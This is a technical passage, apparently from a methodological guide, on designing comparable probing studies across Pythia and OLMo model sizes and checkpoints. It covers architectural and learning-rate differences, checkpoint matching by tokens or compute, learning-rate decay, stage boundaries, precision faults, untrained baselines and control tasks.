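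Width also changes the size of the probe. A linear probe for 17 part-of-speech tags has about 8,700 weights on the 70M model and 87,000 on the 12B model, whose activation vectors are ten times as long. A larger probe can fit more patterns, including ones that occur only by chance in its training sentences. The 1B and 1.4B models are the only two of the original eight with the same width, so their probes are the same size.

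Each layer divides its attention among several heads, each of which weights earlier tokens separately. In Pythia, the width per head is 64 at 70M, 160M and 410M, 256 at 1B, 128 at 1.4B, 80 at 2.8B, and 128 at 6.9B and 12B. The 1B model is the outlier again, with eight very wide heads per layer. It has 128 heads in total, fewer than the 160M model's 144 and a third of the 384 in both the 410M and 1.4B models. The models encode token order by rotating a quarter of the numbers in each head, which is 16 numbers per head at 410M, 64 at 1B and 20 at 2.8B.

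A model with fewer heads has fewer attention patterns in each layer, although each can carry more information. Head width could therefore affect a probe for relations between words, such as subject and verb, more than a probe for a property of a single word. It certainly affects a study that counts heads with a particular function or trains a probe on the output of one head. The 70M, 160M and 410M models have the same head width, as do the 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B models.

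*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) compares six Pythia sizes between 14M and 1.4B but excludes the 1B model, partly because of its depth and because one of its released checkpoints is defective. Excluding 1B seems a sensible default for any plot across sizes. Researchers who include it should check that their conclusions hold without it.

### Training text per parameter

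All Pythia models process about 300 billion tokens, so the smaller ones get far more text for their size. The 70M model has about 15,900 tokens per non-embedding parameter and the 12B model has 26, a 600-fold difference. The 70M model reaches the 12B model's final ratio at about step 239, before it has learned much about parts of speech.

At the last checkpoint, then, a small model has probably learned most of what it can hold, and may even have begun to lose some of it, while the 12B model could still be improving quickly. If a probe finds a gap between them, more training might widen it. Any two sizes will be at different stages of learning, because models of different sizes trained on the same amount of text get different amounts per parameter. Neighbouring sizes are the closest, with text-to-parameter ratios of 372 and 248 for 1B and 1.4B, and 47 and 26 for 6.9B and 12B.

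Comparing checkpoints with equal ratios of tokens to parameters brings back the differences that the shared data order removes. The 1.4B model reaches 26 tokens per parameter at about step 15,000. At that point, it has seen only a tenth of the text that the finished 12B model has seen, and its learning rate is still close to its peak.

The input and output embedding tables hold 73% of the 70M model's parameters and 4% of the 12B model's. The shares are closest between the 6.9B and 12B models. A probe can often tell a word's usual part of speech from its token's entry in the input table alone. In a small model, more of a probe's score may come from this table than in a large one. Probing both the table's output and a later layer would show how much the layers add at each size.

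Counting the embedding tables as part of a model's size also changes how steep a trend looks on a plot. From 70M to 12B, the total number of parameters grows 168-fold and the number of non-embedding parameters 599-fold, so on a logarithmic axis a trend in probe scores looks about a quarter steeper against the total than against the non-embedding count. Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size by the non-embedding count for most analyses, although the models are named by their total counts.

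### Settings that differ at one or two sizes

Most Pythia models were trained in fp16, a 16-bit number format. According to the project notes at ecosyste.ms, the 1B model was trained in bf16 instead because its loss (prediction error) jumped late in training with fp16 and did not recover. Bf16 is also a 16-bit format, but it covers a wider range of values and rounds them more coarsely. This difference probably has little effect on a probe, and comparisons that leave out the 1B model avoid it.

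The largest models may also have started from a different distribution of weights. Biderman and colleagues list one initialization method for every size, but later evidence contradicts this. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an unsigned web page, reports that the configurations for 6.9B and 12B omitted an initialization value, which changed the distribution of their starting weights. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) also finds two initialization recipes among five Pythia sizes and assigns 6.9B to the second. The evidence is therefore stronger for 6.9B than for 12B.

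If this is right, it matters most at the start of training, because a different spread of starting weights could change both the untrained baseline and the first few hundred steps. A researcher can check by loading the step-0 checkpoints and comparing the standard deviation of the same type of weight matrix at each size, allowing for any planned change with width or depth. Comparing only models of 2.8B or below avoids the problem, as does comparing 6.9B with 12B if both have the same omission.

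The last difference is the number of rows in each token table, which shows only in the parameter counts. Subtracting the non-embedding parameters from the total and dividing by twice the width gives 50,304 rows for the six smaller sizes, 50,432 for 6.9B and 50,688 for 12B, although all eight use the same tokenizer. These are the smallest multiples of 128, 256 and 512, respectively, that can hold the vocabulary. They match how Biderman and colleagues split the models across processors, with most sizes left whole, 6.9B split in two and 12B split in four. The extra rows are almost certainly padding that lets the tables divide evenly.

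Padding rows correspond to no token, so they never enter the activations and can't affect an ordinary probe. They do affect methods that use the output embedding table to turn activations into word predictions. Dropping every row beyond the real vocabulary makes those predictions comparable across model sizes.

### The best-matched pairs

Every pair of sizes differs in something besides size, but some pairs differ much less than others. The size ratios in this table use non-embedding parameter counts, which for 14M and 31M come from the formula above.

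| Pair | Size ratio | Shared | Different, apart from width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M and 31M | 4.0 | Depth, head width, learning rate | Number of heads (4 and 8) |
| 31M and 70M | 4.0 | Depth, number of heads, learning rate | Head width (32 and 64) |
| 410M and 1.4B | 4.0 | Depth, number of heads, number format | Head width (64 and 128), learning rate (3.0 and 2.0 × 10⁻⁴) |
| 1B and 1.4B | 1.5 | Width, size of token tables | Depth, heads, learning rate, number format |
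| 6.9B and 12B | 1.8 | Learning rate, head width, number format | Depth (32 and 36), number of heads (32 and 40), padding |

The three smallest models come closest to a pure test of size, or at least of width, and PolyPythias provides repeated runs of each. But they are so small that results from them may not carry over to models that people use. Without their token tables, the 14M and 31M models have only 1.2 and 4.7 million parameters.

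The doubt about which data the original 14M and 31M models were trained on also affects comparisons between sizes. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* reports that their repositories held models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026 and now hold models trained on the standard Pile, so anyone using an older download could be comparing models that differ in training data as well as size.

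Among the larger models, 410M and 1.4B are the best pair to compare. Their learning rates differ only by a factor of 1.5, and their fourfold difference in size means an effect of size might be visible. The 6.9B and 12B models have the same learning rate, but their sizes differ by less than a factor of two and there is only one run of each per data version, so chance variation could easily hide a real effect.

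### How Pythia v0 became v1

The current models are the second version of the suite. In the first, now called v0, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of four million tokens and the other five used two million. The learning rate also fell to different final values, a tenth of the peak in models up to 2.8B and zero in the 6.9B and 12B models.

Both differences would have complicated probing. In v0, the 410M and 1B models had the same peak learning rate, but the 410M model made half as many updates on the same amount of text. The 2.8B and 6.9B models had different kinds of learning-rate schedule, so any comparison between them at the end of training was also a comparison of schedules, and a falling learning rate tends to settle a model's weights. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training*, a study of the weights and activations of early Pythia models, mentions configuration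 differences that affected the learning-rate schedule, and says the Pythia team thought these were unlikely to change the study's findings.

Biderman and colleagues had used larger batches for some sizes because they weren't sure that one batch size would work for all, but they found while training v0 that it would. They then retrained every model on both versions of the data, with batches of two million tokens and a final learning rate of a tenth of the peak. They also added the checkpoints before step 1,000 and switched to a faster implementation of attention. The new models replaced the old ones under the same names on March 31, 2023. By their figures, one full set of eight models took about 136,000 GPU-hours, so retraining both sets took about 272,000.

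The Pythia paper reports that all its analyses were rerun and that the changes made no significant difference. EleutherAI reports the same for benchmark scores. This is some evidence that a twofold difference in batch size doesn't greatly alter a finished model. It is much weaker evidence that probe scores early in training also change little, especially because v0 had no checkpoints before step 1,000.

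Papers from before April 2023 describe v0 models, whose weights are now available only under names ending in "-v0". According to EleutherAI's *pythia 12b deduped v0*, EleutherAI doubled the checkpoint labels of the three v0 models trained with larger batches so that they match the other models by token count. The 1.4B checkpoint labeled "step1000" was therefore saved after 500 updates. EleutherAI had also renamed the models in January 2023, when it began counting the token embedding tables in each model's size. The present 70M model used to be called 19M, 410M was 350M and 12B was 13B. According to the notes at ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI at the same time replaced a model that a typo had made smaller than intended.

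Running a probe on the old and new versions of the 410M model would show how sensitive the probe is to a doubled batch size, and the same comparison at 6.9B would show how sensitive it is to the final learning rate. The 70M model kept its batch size and learning rate, so the difference between its two versions would give a rough estimate of how much the new attention code and rounding differences matter by themselves. With only one run of each version, only large effects would be detectable.

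### The same audit for OLMo

AI2 built the OLMo models both for scientific study and to compete with other models, and OLMo's settings vary more between model sizes than Pythia's do. This table covers pretraining, and its batch sizes for OLMo 2 and 3 are the number of sequences multiplied by the sequence length.

| Model | Layers | Width | Query heads / key-value heads | Tokens per batch | Peak learning rate | Schedule |
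|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 16 / 16 | About 4M | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Linear |
| OLMo 1 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 / 32 | About 4M | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Linear |
| OLMo 2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 16 / 16 | 2.1M | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Cosine over 5T tokens, stopped at about 4T |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 / 32 | 4.2M | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Cosine over 5T, stopped at about 4T |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 40 / 40 | 8.4M | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Cosine over 5T, completed |
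| OLMo 2 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 40 / 8 | 8.4M | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Cosine over 6.5T, stopped at about 6T |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 / 32 | 4.2M | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Cosine, second half stretched to end at 5.93T |
| OLMo 3 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 40 / 8 | 8.4M | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Cosine over 5.93T, stopped at 5.5T |

OLMo does better than Pythia in one respect. Depth never falls as size rises, and every model has a width of 128 per head.

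The two OLMo 1 sizes have fairly similar batch sizes and learning rates. Their main design difference is weight tying, which means using the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. Groeneveld and colleagues tied the tables in the 1B model but not in the 7B model. Because a tied table has to serve both purposes, tying could change what a probe finds in the first and last layers, so the middle layers are safer to compare.

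The published settings for OLMo 1 also contain two inconsistencies. Groeneveld and colleagues give the 1B model's warm-up, the opening period in which the learning rate climbs to its peak, as 2,000 steps in their table of settings but as 5,000 steps for all sizes in their text. The released configuration files should show which is correct. The table also gives the 7B model's width as 4,086, which must be a misprint for 4,096, since 4,086 doesn't divide evenly among 32 attention heads.

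In OLMo 2, models of different sizes can have seen different amounts of text at the same step number. The settings in Walsh and colleagues give batches of 2,097,152 tokens for the 1B model, 4,194,304 for the 7B model and 8,388,608 for the 13B and 32B models. At step 100,000, the 13B model has therefore seen four times as much text as the 1B model. All four sizes warm up the learning rate over 2,000 steps, which is 4.2 billion tokens for the 1B model and 16.8 billion for the two largest. After 10 billion tokens, the 7B model is already at its peak learning rate, while the 13B and 32B models are only 60% of the way to theirs. Pythia's part-of-speech scores were rising steeply at 10 billion tokens, so this difference in learning rate could be enough to cause a difference in early probe scores.

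The peak learning rates follow no trend with size. The 13B model's is three times the 7B model's, and the 32B model's lies between them. The final pretraining rates also vary, because Walsh and colleagues cut some schedules short. The 7B model stops at about a fifth of its peak rate, the 13B model at a tenth and the 32B model at roughly 11%. From smallest to largest, the four models have about 4,000, 560, 380 and 190 training tokens per parameter by their nominal sizes, which is a wide range but far narrower than Pythia's.

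The 32B model also differs in using grouped-query attention. In ordinary attention, each head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others, then copies in a blend of their value vectors. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values. The 32B model's 40 query heads share eight sets, so each token's keys in a layer contain 1,024 numbers, compared with 5,120 in the 13B model. A probe on the layer's output has the same shape in both models, but less distinct information passes between tokens in each layer of the 32B model. Probes on the keys or values themselves could not be compared directly between the two models.

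The closest pair in OLMo 2 is the 1B and 7B models, which have the same schedule, head width and type of attention and similar learning rates, but whose batch sizes differ by a factor of two. The comparison should stop before mid-training, because Walsh and colleagues describe a single mid-training run for the 1B model and an average of several runs for the larger ones. The 13B and 32B models have the same width and batch size but differ in depth, attention and learning rate.

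OLMo 3 allows only one size comparison, 7B against 32B, and it combines most of these differences. The 32B model has twice the depth, batch size and peak learning rate of the 7B model, and only the 32B model uses grouped-query attention. Their learning rate schedules also differ in shape, because Ettinger and colleagues stretched the second half of the 7B model's schedule and cut the 32B model's short. At the start of mid-training, the learning rate jumps to about 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ for both models, which is a sevenfold rise for the 7B model and just over threefold for the 32B model. A change in probe scores at that point may therefore come more from the jump than from the new data.

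Ettinger and colleagues call the 32B model's higher learning rate unintuitive, but say that its larger batch size partly compensates. How much it compensates depends on the measure. The ratio of learning rate to batch size is the same for both models. Ettinger and colleagues use a different measure, training temperature, which is the square of the learning rate divided by the batch size. Its peak is twice as high for the 32B model.

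### Should the learning rate depend on size?

The case for adjusting the learning rate is that no single rate suits every model size. Large models usually need lower rates to train stably. At 1.0 × 10⁻³, the 12B model might have failed to train at all, and at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, the 70M model would have learned more slowly than it could. A comparison at one fixed rate would show which size happened to suit that rate. Developers also adjust the rate in practice, so results from a suite that does the same apply better to the models people build.

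If the learning rate falls at nearly every increase in model size, a difference in when two models learn something may be due to either their size or their learning rate. Holding the learning rate constant across sizes would rule out the second explanation.

The case for adjusting learning rates by model size would be stronger if each model were known to have the best rate for its size. The published recipes use rates that worked, but give little reason to think they were optimal. Pythia's settings largely follow those of GPT-3, but Biderman and colleagues used batches four to eight times as large as GPT-3's for models up to 1B parameters, and the best learning rate usually depends on batch size. OLMo 2's rates go up and down as model size increases.

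Pythia also suggests that using the same settings at every model size can hurt performance less than expected. Biderman and colleagues used the same large batch size throughout, against the common view that small models need small batches. They also ran the attention and feed-forward parts in parallel in every model, which developers generally avoid below six billion parameters. They expected the small models to perform worse as a result, but these did as well as OPT models of the same size. This doesn't show that replacing an eightfold range of learning rates with a single rate would do as little harm, though replacing a smaller range might.

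A study that only uses released checkpoints can attribute a difference to model size together with the learning rate usually used at that size, then confirm it on two model sizes trained at the same learning rate. This is enough for most purposes, including predicting how the next model trained by a similar recipe will behave, but it doesn't establish that size itself caused the difference.

A modest amount of retraining could test that claim for small models. A researcher would train the 70M model at the 410M model's learning rate and the 410M model at the 70M model's, keep everything else the same, and run the probe on all four combinations. If the timing follows the learning rate at both sizes, size wasn't the cause. Biderman and colleagues report 510 GPU-hours for a full 70M run and 2,540 for a 410M run. Most of the rise in part-of-speech scores happens by step 10,000, so both new runs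 could stop there and together take a little over 200 GPU-hours. They should still use the full 143,000-step schedule, since a shorter one would change the learning rate at every step.

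## Matching checkpoints across runs and sizes

Anyone comparing two models over training needs a rule for pairing their checkpoints. Within one data version of Pythia, researchers can pair them by step number, but in OLMo 2 one size may have seen up to four times as much text as another at the same step. Researchers can also pair checkpoints by tokens seen, fraction of training, compute or loss. The choice can determine the result, since a larger model may learn something after less text but more computation than a smaller one.

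### Choosing a clock

| Clock | How to calculate it | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Number of weight updates | How many updates does a model need before a probe succeeds? |
| Tokens seen | Steps × tokens per batch | How much text does it need? |
| Fraction of training | Tokens seen ÷ tokens in the whole run | How far along its own schedule is the model? |
| Compute | About 6 × parameters × tokens seen | What does a fixed training budget buy at each size? |
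| Loss | Prediction error on the same held-out text | Do models that predict equally well also represent the same things? |

Tokens seen is the best default for matching checkpoints when making claims about what a model learns from text. If the models use different tokenizers, equal token counts can mean different amounts of text. Multiplying each count by its tokenizer's average bytes per token, measured on the same text sample, converts both counts to bytes.

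When two runs share their batches, their checkpoints can be matched by either step or token count. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares a transformer with two kinds of network that don't use attention, a recurrent network and a state-space model. All three used the same tokenizer and processed the same sequences at the same steps. From step 80 on, the probabilities they gave to words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures. But each step had a quarter as many tokens as a Pythia step, so the runs ended at step 4,000 with exactly as many tokens processed as Pythia has at step 1,000.

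Comparing checkpoints by fraction of training can make two runs look more alike than they are. One measure in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is how similar a word's vector at each checkpoint is to its vector at the last one. This similarity levelled off after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 trillion in OLMo 3 7B, which is about a third of each run despite the twentyfold difference in tokens.

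The measure compares each checkpoint with the end of the same run, so it has to reach its maximum there, however long the run is. The learning rate also falls on a schedule fitted to the run's length, and it determines how far the vectors can still move. For both reasons, the results don't establish that models learn word meanings at a pace set by the length of the run. A probe scored against human labels avoids the first problem. Fraction of training is therefore useful for determining when a model settles, but much less useful for determining when it learned something.

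Walsh and colleagues estimate compute with the common approximation in the table, 6 × parameters × tokens. The finished Pythia 410M model matches the 1.4B model in training compute at about step 36,000 of the larger model's run if the parameter count leaves out the token embedding tables, and at about step 41,000 if it includes them. A study should therefore state which count it uses.

Suppose the 1.4B model passes some probe threshold at step 2,000 and the 410M model passes it at step 4,000. The larger model needed half as much text but twice as much compute, because it has four times the non-embedding parameters. So "larger models learn it earlier" is true here only when checkpoints are matched by the amount of text seen, not by compute.

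Matching by loss pairs models that predict text equally well. The test text must be the same for both and new to both. If the tokenizers differ, loss per token isn't comparable, but bits per byte is:

bits per byte = (L × T) / (B × ln 2),

where L is the average loss per token in natural-log units, T is the number of tokens in the test text and B is its length in bytes.

Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal skills. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that loss can fall smoothly while a model acquires particular skills suddenly. This makes loss useful as a second measure of training progress for matching checkpoints. If a larger model still scores higher on a probe when both models have the same loss, its advantage goes beyond better overall prediction. If the gap disappears, the larger model may just be further along the same learning path.

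### Converting steps to tokens

Pythia and OLMo 2 1B use batches of 2,097,152 tokens, and OLMo 2 7B uses batches of 4,194,304. Multiplying the batch size by a checkpoint's step number gives the number of tokens the model has been trained on.

| Step | Pythia, any size | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1B tokens | 2.1B | 4.2B |
| 5,000 | 10.5B | 10.5B | 21.0B |
| 10,000 | 21.0B | 21.0B | 41.9B |
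| 36,000 | 75.5B | 75.5B | 151.0B |
| 143,000 | 299.9B | 299.9B | 599.8B |

After 21 billion training tokens, Pythia and OLMo 2 1B are at step 10,000, but OLMo 2 7B is at step 5,000. If a researcher matches checkpoints by token count, the 7B model will therefore have made half as many updates as the others.

At every step, Pythia and OLMo 2 1B have trained on the same number of tokens but not the same text, because their corpora and tokenizers differ. The two OLMo 2 models may also have trained on different text at equal token counts, because their data orders may differ.

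One way to check the conversion from steps to tokens is to apply it to a run's last step. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues list 928,646 as the last numbered pretraining step they used for OLMo 2 7B. At 4,194,304 tokens per step, that is 3.90 trillion tokens, which matches the pretraining total Walsh and colleagues report.

### How closely to space checkpoints

Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia's probe scores rise steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 (about 2 to 21 billion tokens). A grid with one checkpoint every 20 billion tokens would miss almost all of this rise, because its first trained checkpoint would be at about step 9,500. The score would be at its untrained baseline at one checkpoint and near its plateau at the next, so a gradual rise would look like a sudden jump.

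Liu and colleagues used roughly this spacing to follow 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word or forming a plural, in nine models. They describe about 20 checkpoints per model within the first trillion tokens, about one every 20 billion. Twenty checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart, so the spacing was probably wider in the longer runs. This may have been fine for finding the order in which models become able to do tasks from examples in a prompt, but it would be too coarse for a part-of-speech probe.

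The spacing of checkpoints matters more than their number. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used 27 Pythia checkpoints but none between steps 3,000 and 13,000, so only two fell between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Michaelov and colleagues used only 20, but they doubled the step number each time for most of the run, so four fell in the same range. A good way to start is to probe checkpoints at successive doublings of the step number, find the interval where the score changes most, and then probe every available checkpoint inside it.

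For OLMo, the best resource for studying early learning is a separate AI2 release of OLMo 2 1B checkpoints from the start of training. It has 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000, and covers about 76 billion tokens. Ten of them fall between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the same number as in Pythia.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed all 37 checkpoints for the difference between pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy across layers was about 95% by step 4,000 and barely changed afterwards. Checkpoints spaced 20 billion tokens apart would have shown only the plateau.

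Reblitz-Richardson dates the onset of this distinction to step 1,000, the first trained checkpoint in the release. The onset could therefore lie anywhere in the first 2.1 billion tokens. It is safer to report any onset as an interval, from the last checkpoint below the threshold to the first one above it.

However, spacing checkpoints more closely doesn't always locate an onset more precisely. For a harder set of sentences, in which the moral difference depends on several words together, four repetitions of the probing with different seeds gave onsets ranging from step 4,000 to step 7,000. All four used the same model run, so this spread came from the probing procedure, and checkpoints every 100 steps wouldn't have removed it.

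Some changes happen too early in training for any of the OLMo releases to capture. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues report that Pythia models start to favour correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love", by about 100 million tokens. This is around step 48, between the Pythia checkpoints at steps 32 and 64. The first trained checkpoint comes after 2.1 billion tokens in the OLMo 2 1B release and after 4.2 billion in the OLMo 3 7B checkpoints that Abkenar and colleagues used. To study this stage, researchers need Pythia, PolyPythias or another suite with checkpoints from the first few hundred steps.

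### Decaying the learning rate before a comparison

A checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from a finished model trained on the same amount of text. At the checkpoint, the learning rate is still high, so each batch changes the weights by a relatively large amount. The finished model has been through a period of small updates, in which the weights settle and the loss usually falls.

Pythia at step 36,000, for instance, has processed 75 billion tokens, but its learning rate is still about 87% of its peak. If Biderman and colleagues had planned a run of 75 billion tokens, the learning rate would have fallen to 10% of its peak by the end.

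This matters when asking what a model trained on a given amount of text would represent, or when comparing a finished model with an unfinished one. It doesn't matter much for finding out when a particular run came to represent something, because the released checkpoints show that run as it happened.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo 2 1B with small changes to its data. They had the compute for only 100,000 steps (210 billion tokens), while AI2's run had continued to about 4 trillion tokens. They followed AI2's learning-rate schedule for 90,000 steps and then reduced the rate linearly to zero. AI2's own checkpoint at step 100,000 would have been a poor comparison because its learning rate was still over 99% of the peak, so any difference could have come from the missing decay instead of the changed data.

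They therefore took AI2's checkpoint at step 90,000 and decayed it in the same way on the original data. The learning rate at step s was

η(s) = η₀ × (1 − (s − 90,000) / 10,000),

where η₀ is the rate at step 90,000. The model keeps training during the decay, so the result belongs at 210 billion tokens on a plot, and not at the 189 billion where the decay started.

The same method would improve a comparison between a finished Pythia model and OLMo 2 1B. At step 143,000 both have processed 299.9 billion tokens, but Pythia's learning rate is at 10% of its peak and OLMo's is at about 99%. A researcher could restart OLMo 2 1B from around step 129,000 and lower its learning rate to 10% of its peak by step 143,000. The two schedules would still differ in shape, since Pythia's rate falls over most of the run, but both models would end with a period of small updates.

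Properly decaying the learning rate from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer state, which includes running averages of past gradients. For Pythia, Biderman and colleagues offer this state for download only at the final step and invite researchers to email them for other steps. Training can restart without it, but the first updates may then disturb the weights, so a short warm-up would be sensible.

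Bordt and Pawelczyk's 100,000-step run took 15 days on one machine with eight H100 processors, so a decay of 10,000 steps would take about a day and a half. That is feasible for the two or three checkpoints that a conclusion depends on, but doing it for every checkpoint on a curve would be wasteful.

### Stage and epoch boundaries

A probe curve can bend because the training changed rather than because the model reached a milestone. Marking known training changes on the plot makes these bends easy to spot. The step numbers below are token counts divided by batch size, except for the two 7B models, for which Shirin Abkenar and colleagues list the last pretraining step.

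| Model | Change | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, deduplicated | Second pass through the data begins | About step 98,700 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Mid-training begins | After step 928,646 (3.90T tokens) |
| OLMo 2 13B | Second pass begins; mid-training begins | About steps 465,000 (3.9T) and 596,000 (5T) |
| OLMo 2 32B | Second pass begins; mid-training begins | About steps 465,000 (3.9T) and 722,000 (6.06T) |
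| OLMo 3 7B | Mid-training begins | After step 1,413,814 (5.93T) |

The Pythia figure is 207 billion tokens divided by 2,097,152 tokens per step, and it differs slightly from the step 98,500 given in *CheckMIABench* because of rounding. Both figures place the boundary between the checkpoints at steps 98,000 and 99,000.

A study of how new text changes a deduplicated model should stop at step 98,000, before the model starts its second pass through the data. The same limit applies to comparisons with the standard version that need both models to be on their first pass. It probably doesn't apply to pythia-2.8b-deduped, because *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* presents evidence that this model was trained on the standard Pile.

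If a probe's score rises during OLMo 2's mid-training, the cause could be the new text or the falling learning rate. To separate them with the decay method, a researcher can train the last pretraining checkpoint on ordinary pretraining text while decaying the learning rate over the same number of steps, then probe the result. Any part of the rise that also appears there doesn't depend on the new text.

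OLMo 2's final models are averages of parallel mid-training runs, and their published token totals include the tokens from every run. Walsh and colleagues give 4.05 trillion tokens for the 7B model, but no single run went beyond 3.95 trillion. For the 13B model, the total is 5.6 trillion, while the longest single run reached 5.3 trillion. Plotting an averaged model at its published total would place it later in training than any of the runs that were averaged.

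OLMo 3 checkpoints are also easy to mismatch because the step count restarts at each training stage. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues list a step 1,000 for the 7B model in pretraining, mid-training and the long-document stage. The number of tokens per step also seems to change. Ettinger and colleagues report that mid-training used 100 billion tokens, and the last step listed for it is 47,600, which implies about 2.1 million tokens per step, half the pretraining figure. The long-document stage used 50 billion tokens over 11,921 steps, or about 4.2 million per step, the same as pretraining. Putting all three stages on one axis therefore requires adding up tokens stage by stage.

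### Numerical precision and other loading faults

Loading a model in fp16 instead of the 32-bit format fp32 halves the memory it needs, but rounds each number by up to about 0.05% and turns anything well above 65,504 into infinity. A single infinite activation can prevent a linear probe from being fitted properly.

Michaelov and colleagues ran every Pythia model in fp32 "because of a known issue with the fp16 precision used during training". They cite a 2024 bug report by L. Liang, "Benchmark tests giving different results", in the repository for EleutherAI's evaluation software. The title concerns benchmark scores, so the report is weak evidence about probes. It is still a good reason to be careful, because all Pythia sizes except 1B were trained in fp16 and any effect could vary between sizes.

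The simplest precaution is to load every checkpoint in fp32 and to name the format in the code instead of relying on the software's default. The 12B model then needs about 47 gigabytes for its weights alone. If that is too much, a researcher can run a few hundred sentences through one of the smaller models in both fp16 and fp32, look for infinite values, and compare the probe scores. Mixing formats within a study is the worst option, because if the large models run in fp16 and the small ones in fp32, a difference in rounding will look like an effect of size.

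Reblitz-Richardson loaded the OLMo models and stored their activations in fp16, then fitted the probes in fp32. The probes' accuracies are far above chance, so rounding can't have destroyed much of the information, but this doesn't show that the same would hold for Pythia.

Another mistake is loading the wrong checkpoint without noticing. According to EleutherAI's *pythia 12b*, the page for the largest model, Hugging Face stores the 154 checkpoints as branches, which are parallel versions of the same files. Code that loads the model without naming a branch, such as "step3000", gets the finished model. A loop with this mistake probes the same weights 154 times and produces a perfectly flat curve. The weights on the step 143,000 branch should be identical to those on the default branch, and the weights on every other branch should differ.

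Published token counts also need checking. Reblitz-Richardson gives about 10 trillion tokens for the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B, but Ettinger and colleagues give 5.93 trillion. Both list 1,413,814 as the last step, which at 4,194,304 tokens per step comes to 5.93 trillion and confirms the lower figure. For the finished OLMo 2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson gives about 2.2 trillion tokens, but Bordt and Pawelczyk give 4 trillion, which agrees with AI2's settings. In an appendix, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues say that OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 were each pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, although OLMo 2's corpus has 3.9 trillion.

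These errors don't affect results stated in steps, such as Reblitz-Richardson's onsets, but they would mislead anyone who converted the steps to a fraction of training. With 10 trillion tokens as the total, a checkpoint halfway through OLMo 3 7B's pretraining would appear to be 30% of the way through.

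## Designing a probe whose scores can be compared

Probe scores from two models may not be comparable even when the models share a tokenizer and a data order, because a score depends on the probe as well as the model. For example, across Pythia's sizes, probes differ in their number of inputs, and the same layer number can fall at different relative depths. Comparing checkpoints of a single model avoids both problems, but the scale of the activations changes during training, which also makes scores harder to compare.

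If every activation in a layer doubled, halving a linear probe's weights would give the same predictions, so scale needn't affect the best possible score. In practice, researchers train probes for a limited number of steps and often penalize large weights. A probe on small activations needs larger weights, which take longer to reach and incur a bigger penalty, so it may score lower even if the information is equally clear. The simplest remedy is to divide each layer's activations at each checkpoint by their root mean square (RMS), the square root of their average squared value, measured on the probe's training sentences.

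### The untrained baseline

A probe can also succeed on a model that has learned nothing. An untrained model still mixes each token's vector with those of other tokens in thousands of arbitrary ways, and a linear probe only needs a weighted sum of the results that predicts the labels. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe may succeed because the model represents the property along a clear direction of its own, or because the property is one of the many that a probe could read from a rich set of random features.

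The trained networks in that study fell between these extremes. Much more of the variation in their activations was related to the probed properties than in untrained copies, and this variation lay in the directions where activations vary most. Some of the tests used images, so language models may differ. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that a feature is absent, because the probe can fail when a model stores many features in overlapping directions.

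A step-0 checkpoint gives a direct baseline if it goes through the same procedure as later checkpoints, including any selection made afterwards, such as reporting only the best layer. Reblitz-Richardson, for instance, tested probes for six moral categories on 16 sentences each and reported the best of 16 layers. At step 0, these best scores were between 62.5% and 75%. Guessing would average 50% in any single layer, but the best of 16 layers would average about 72% if the guesses were independent across layers.

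Untrained baselines also differ in what they randomize. Pythia's step-0 models have random token embeddings and random layers, while many older baselines randomize only the layers and keep the trained embeddings. Comparing a trained model with its step-0 version therefore measures what training contributed overall, while comparing it with the older kind of baseline measures what the trained layers add.

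### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing words. For part of speech, the method works as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, using the frequencies of the real tags.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.
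4. Train the same kind of probe on these tags and test it on new sentences.

The control task randomly assigns each word a fixed tag, so if "run" is assigned "adjective", it counts as an adjective everywhere. A probe can do well on this task only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity. These results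 strongly support using linear probes for part of speech.

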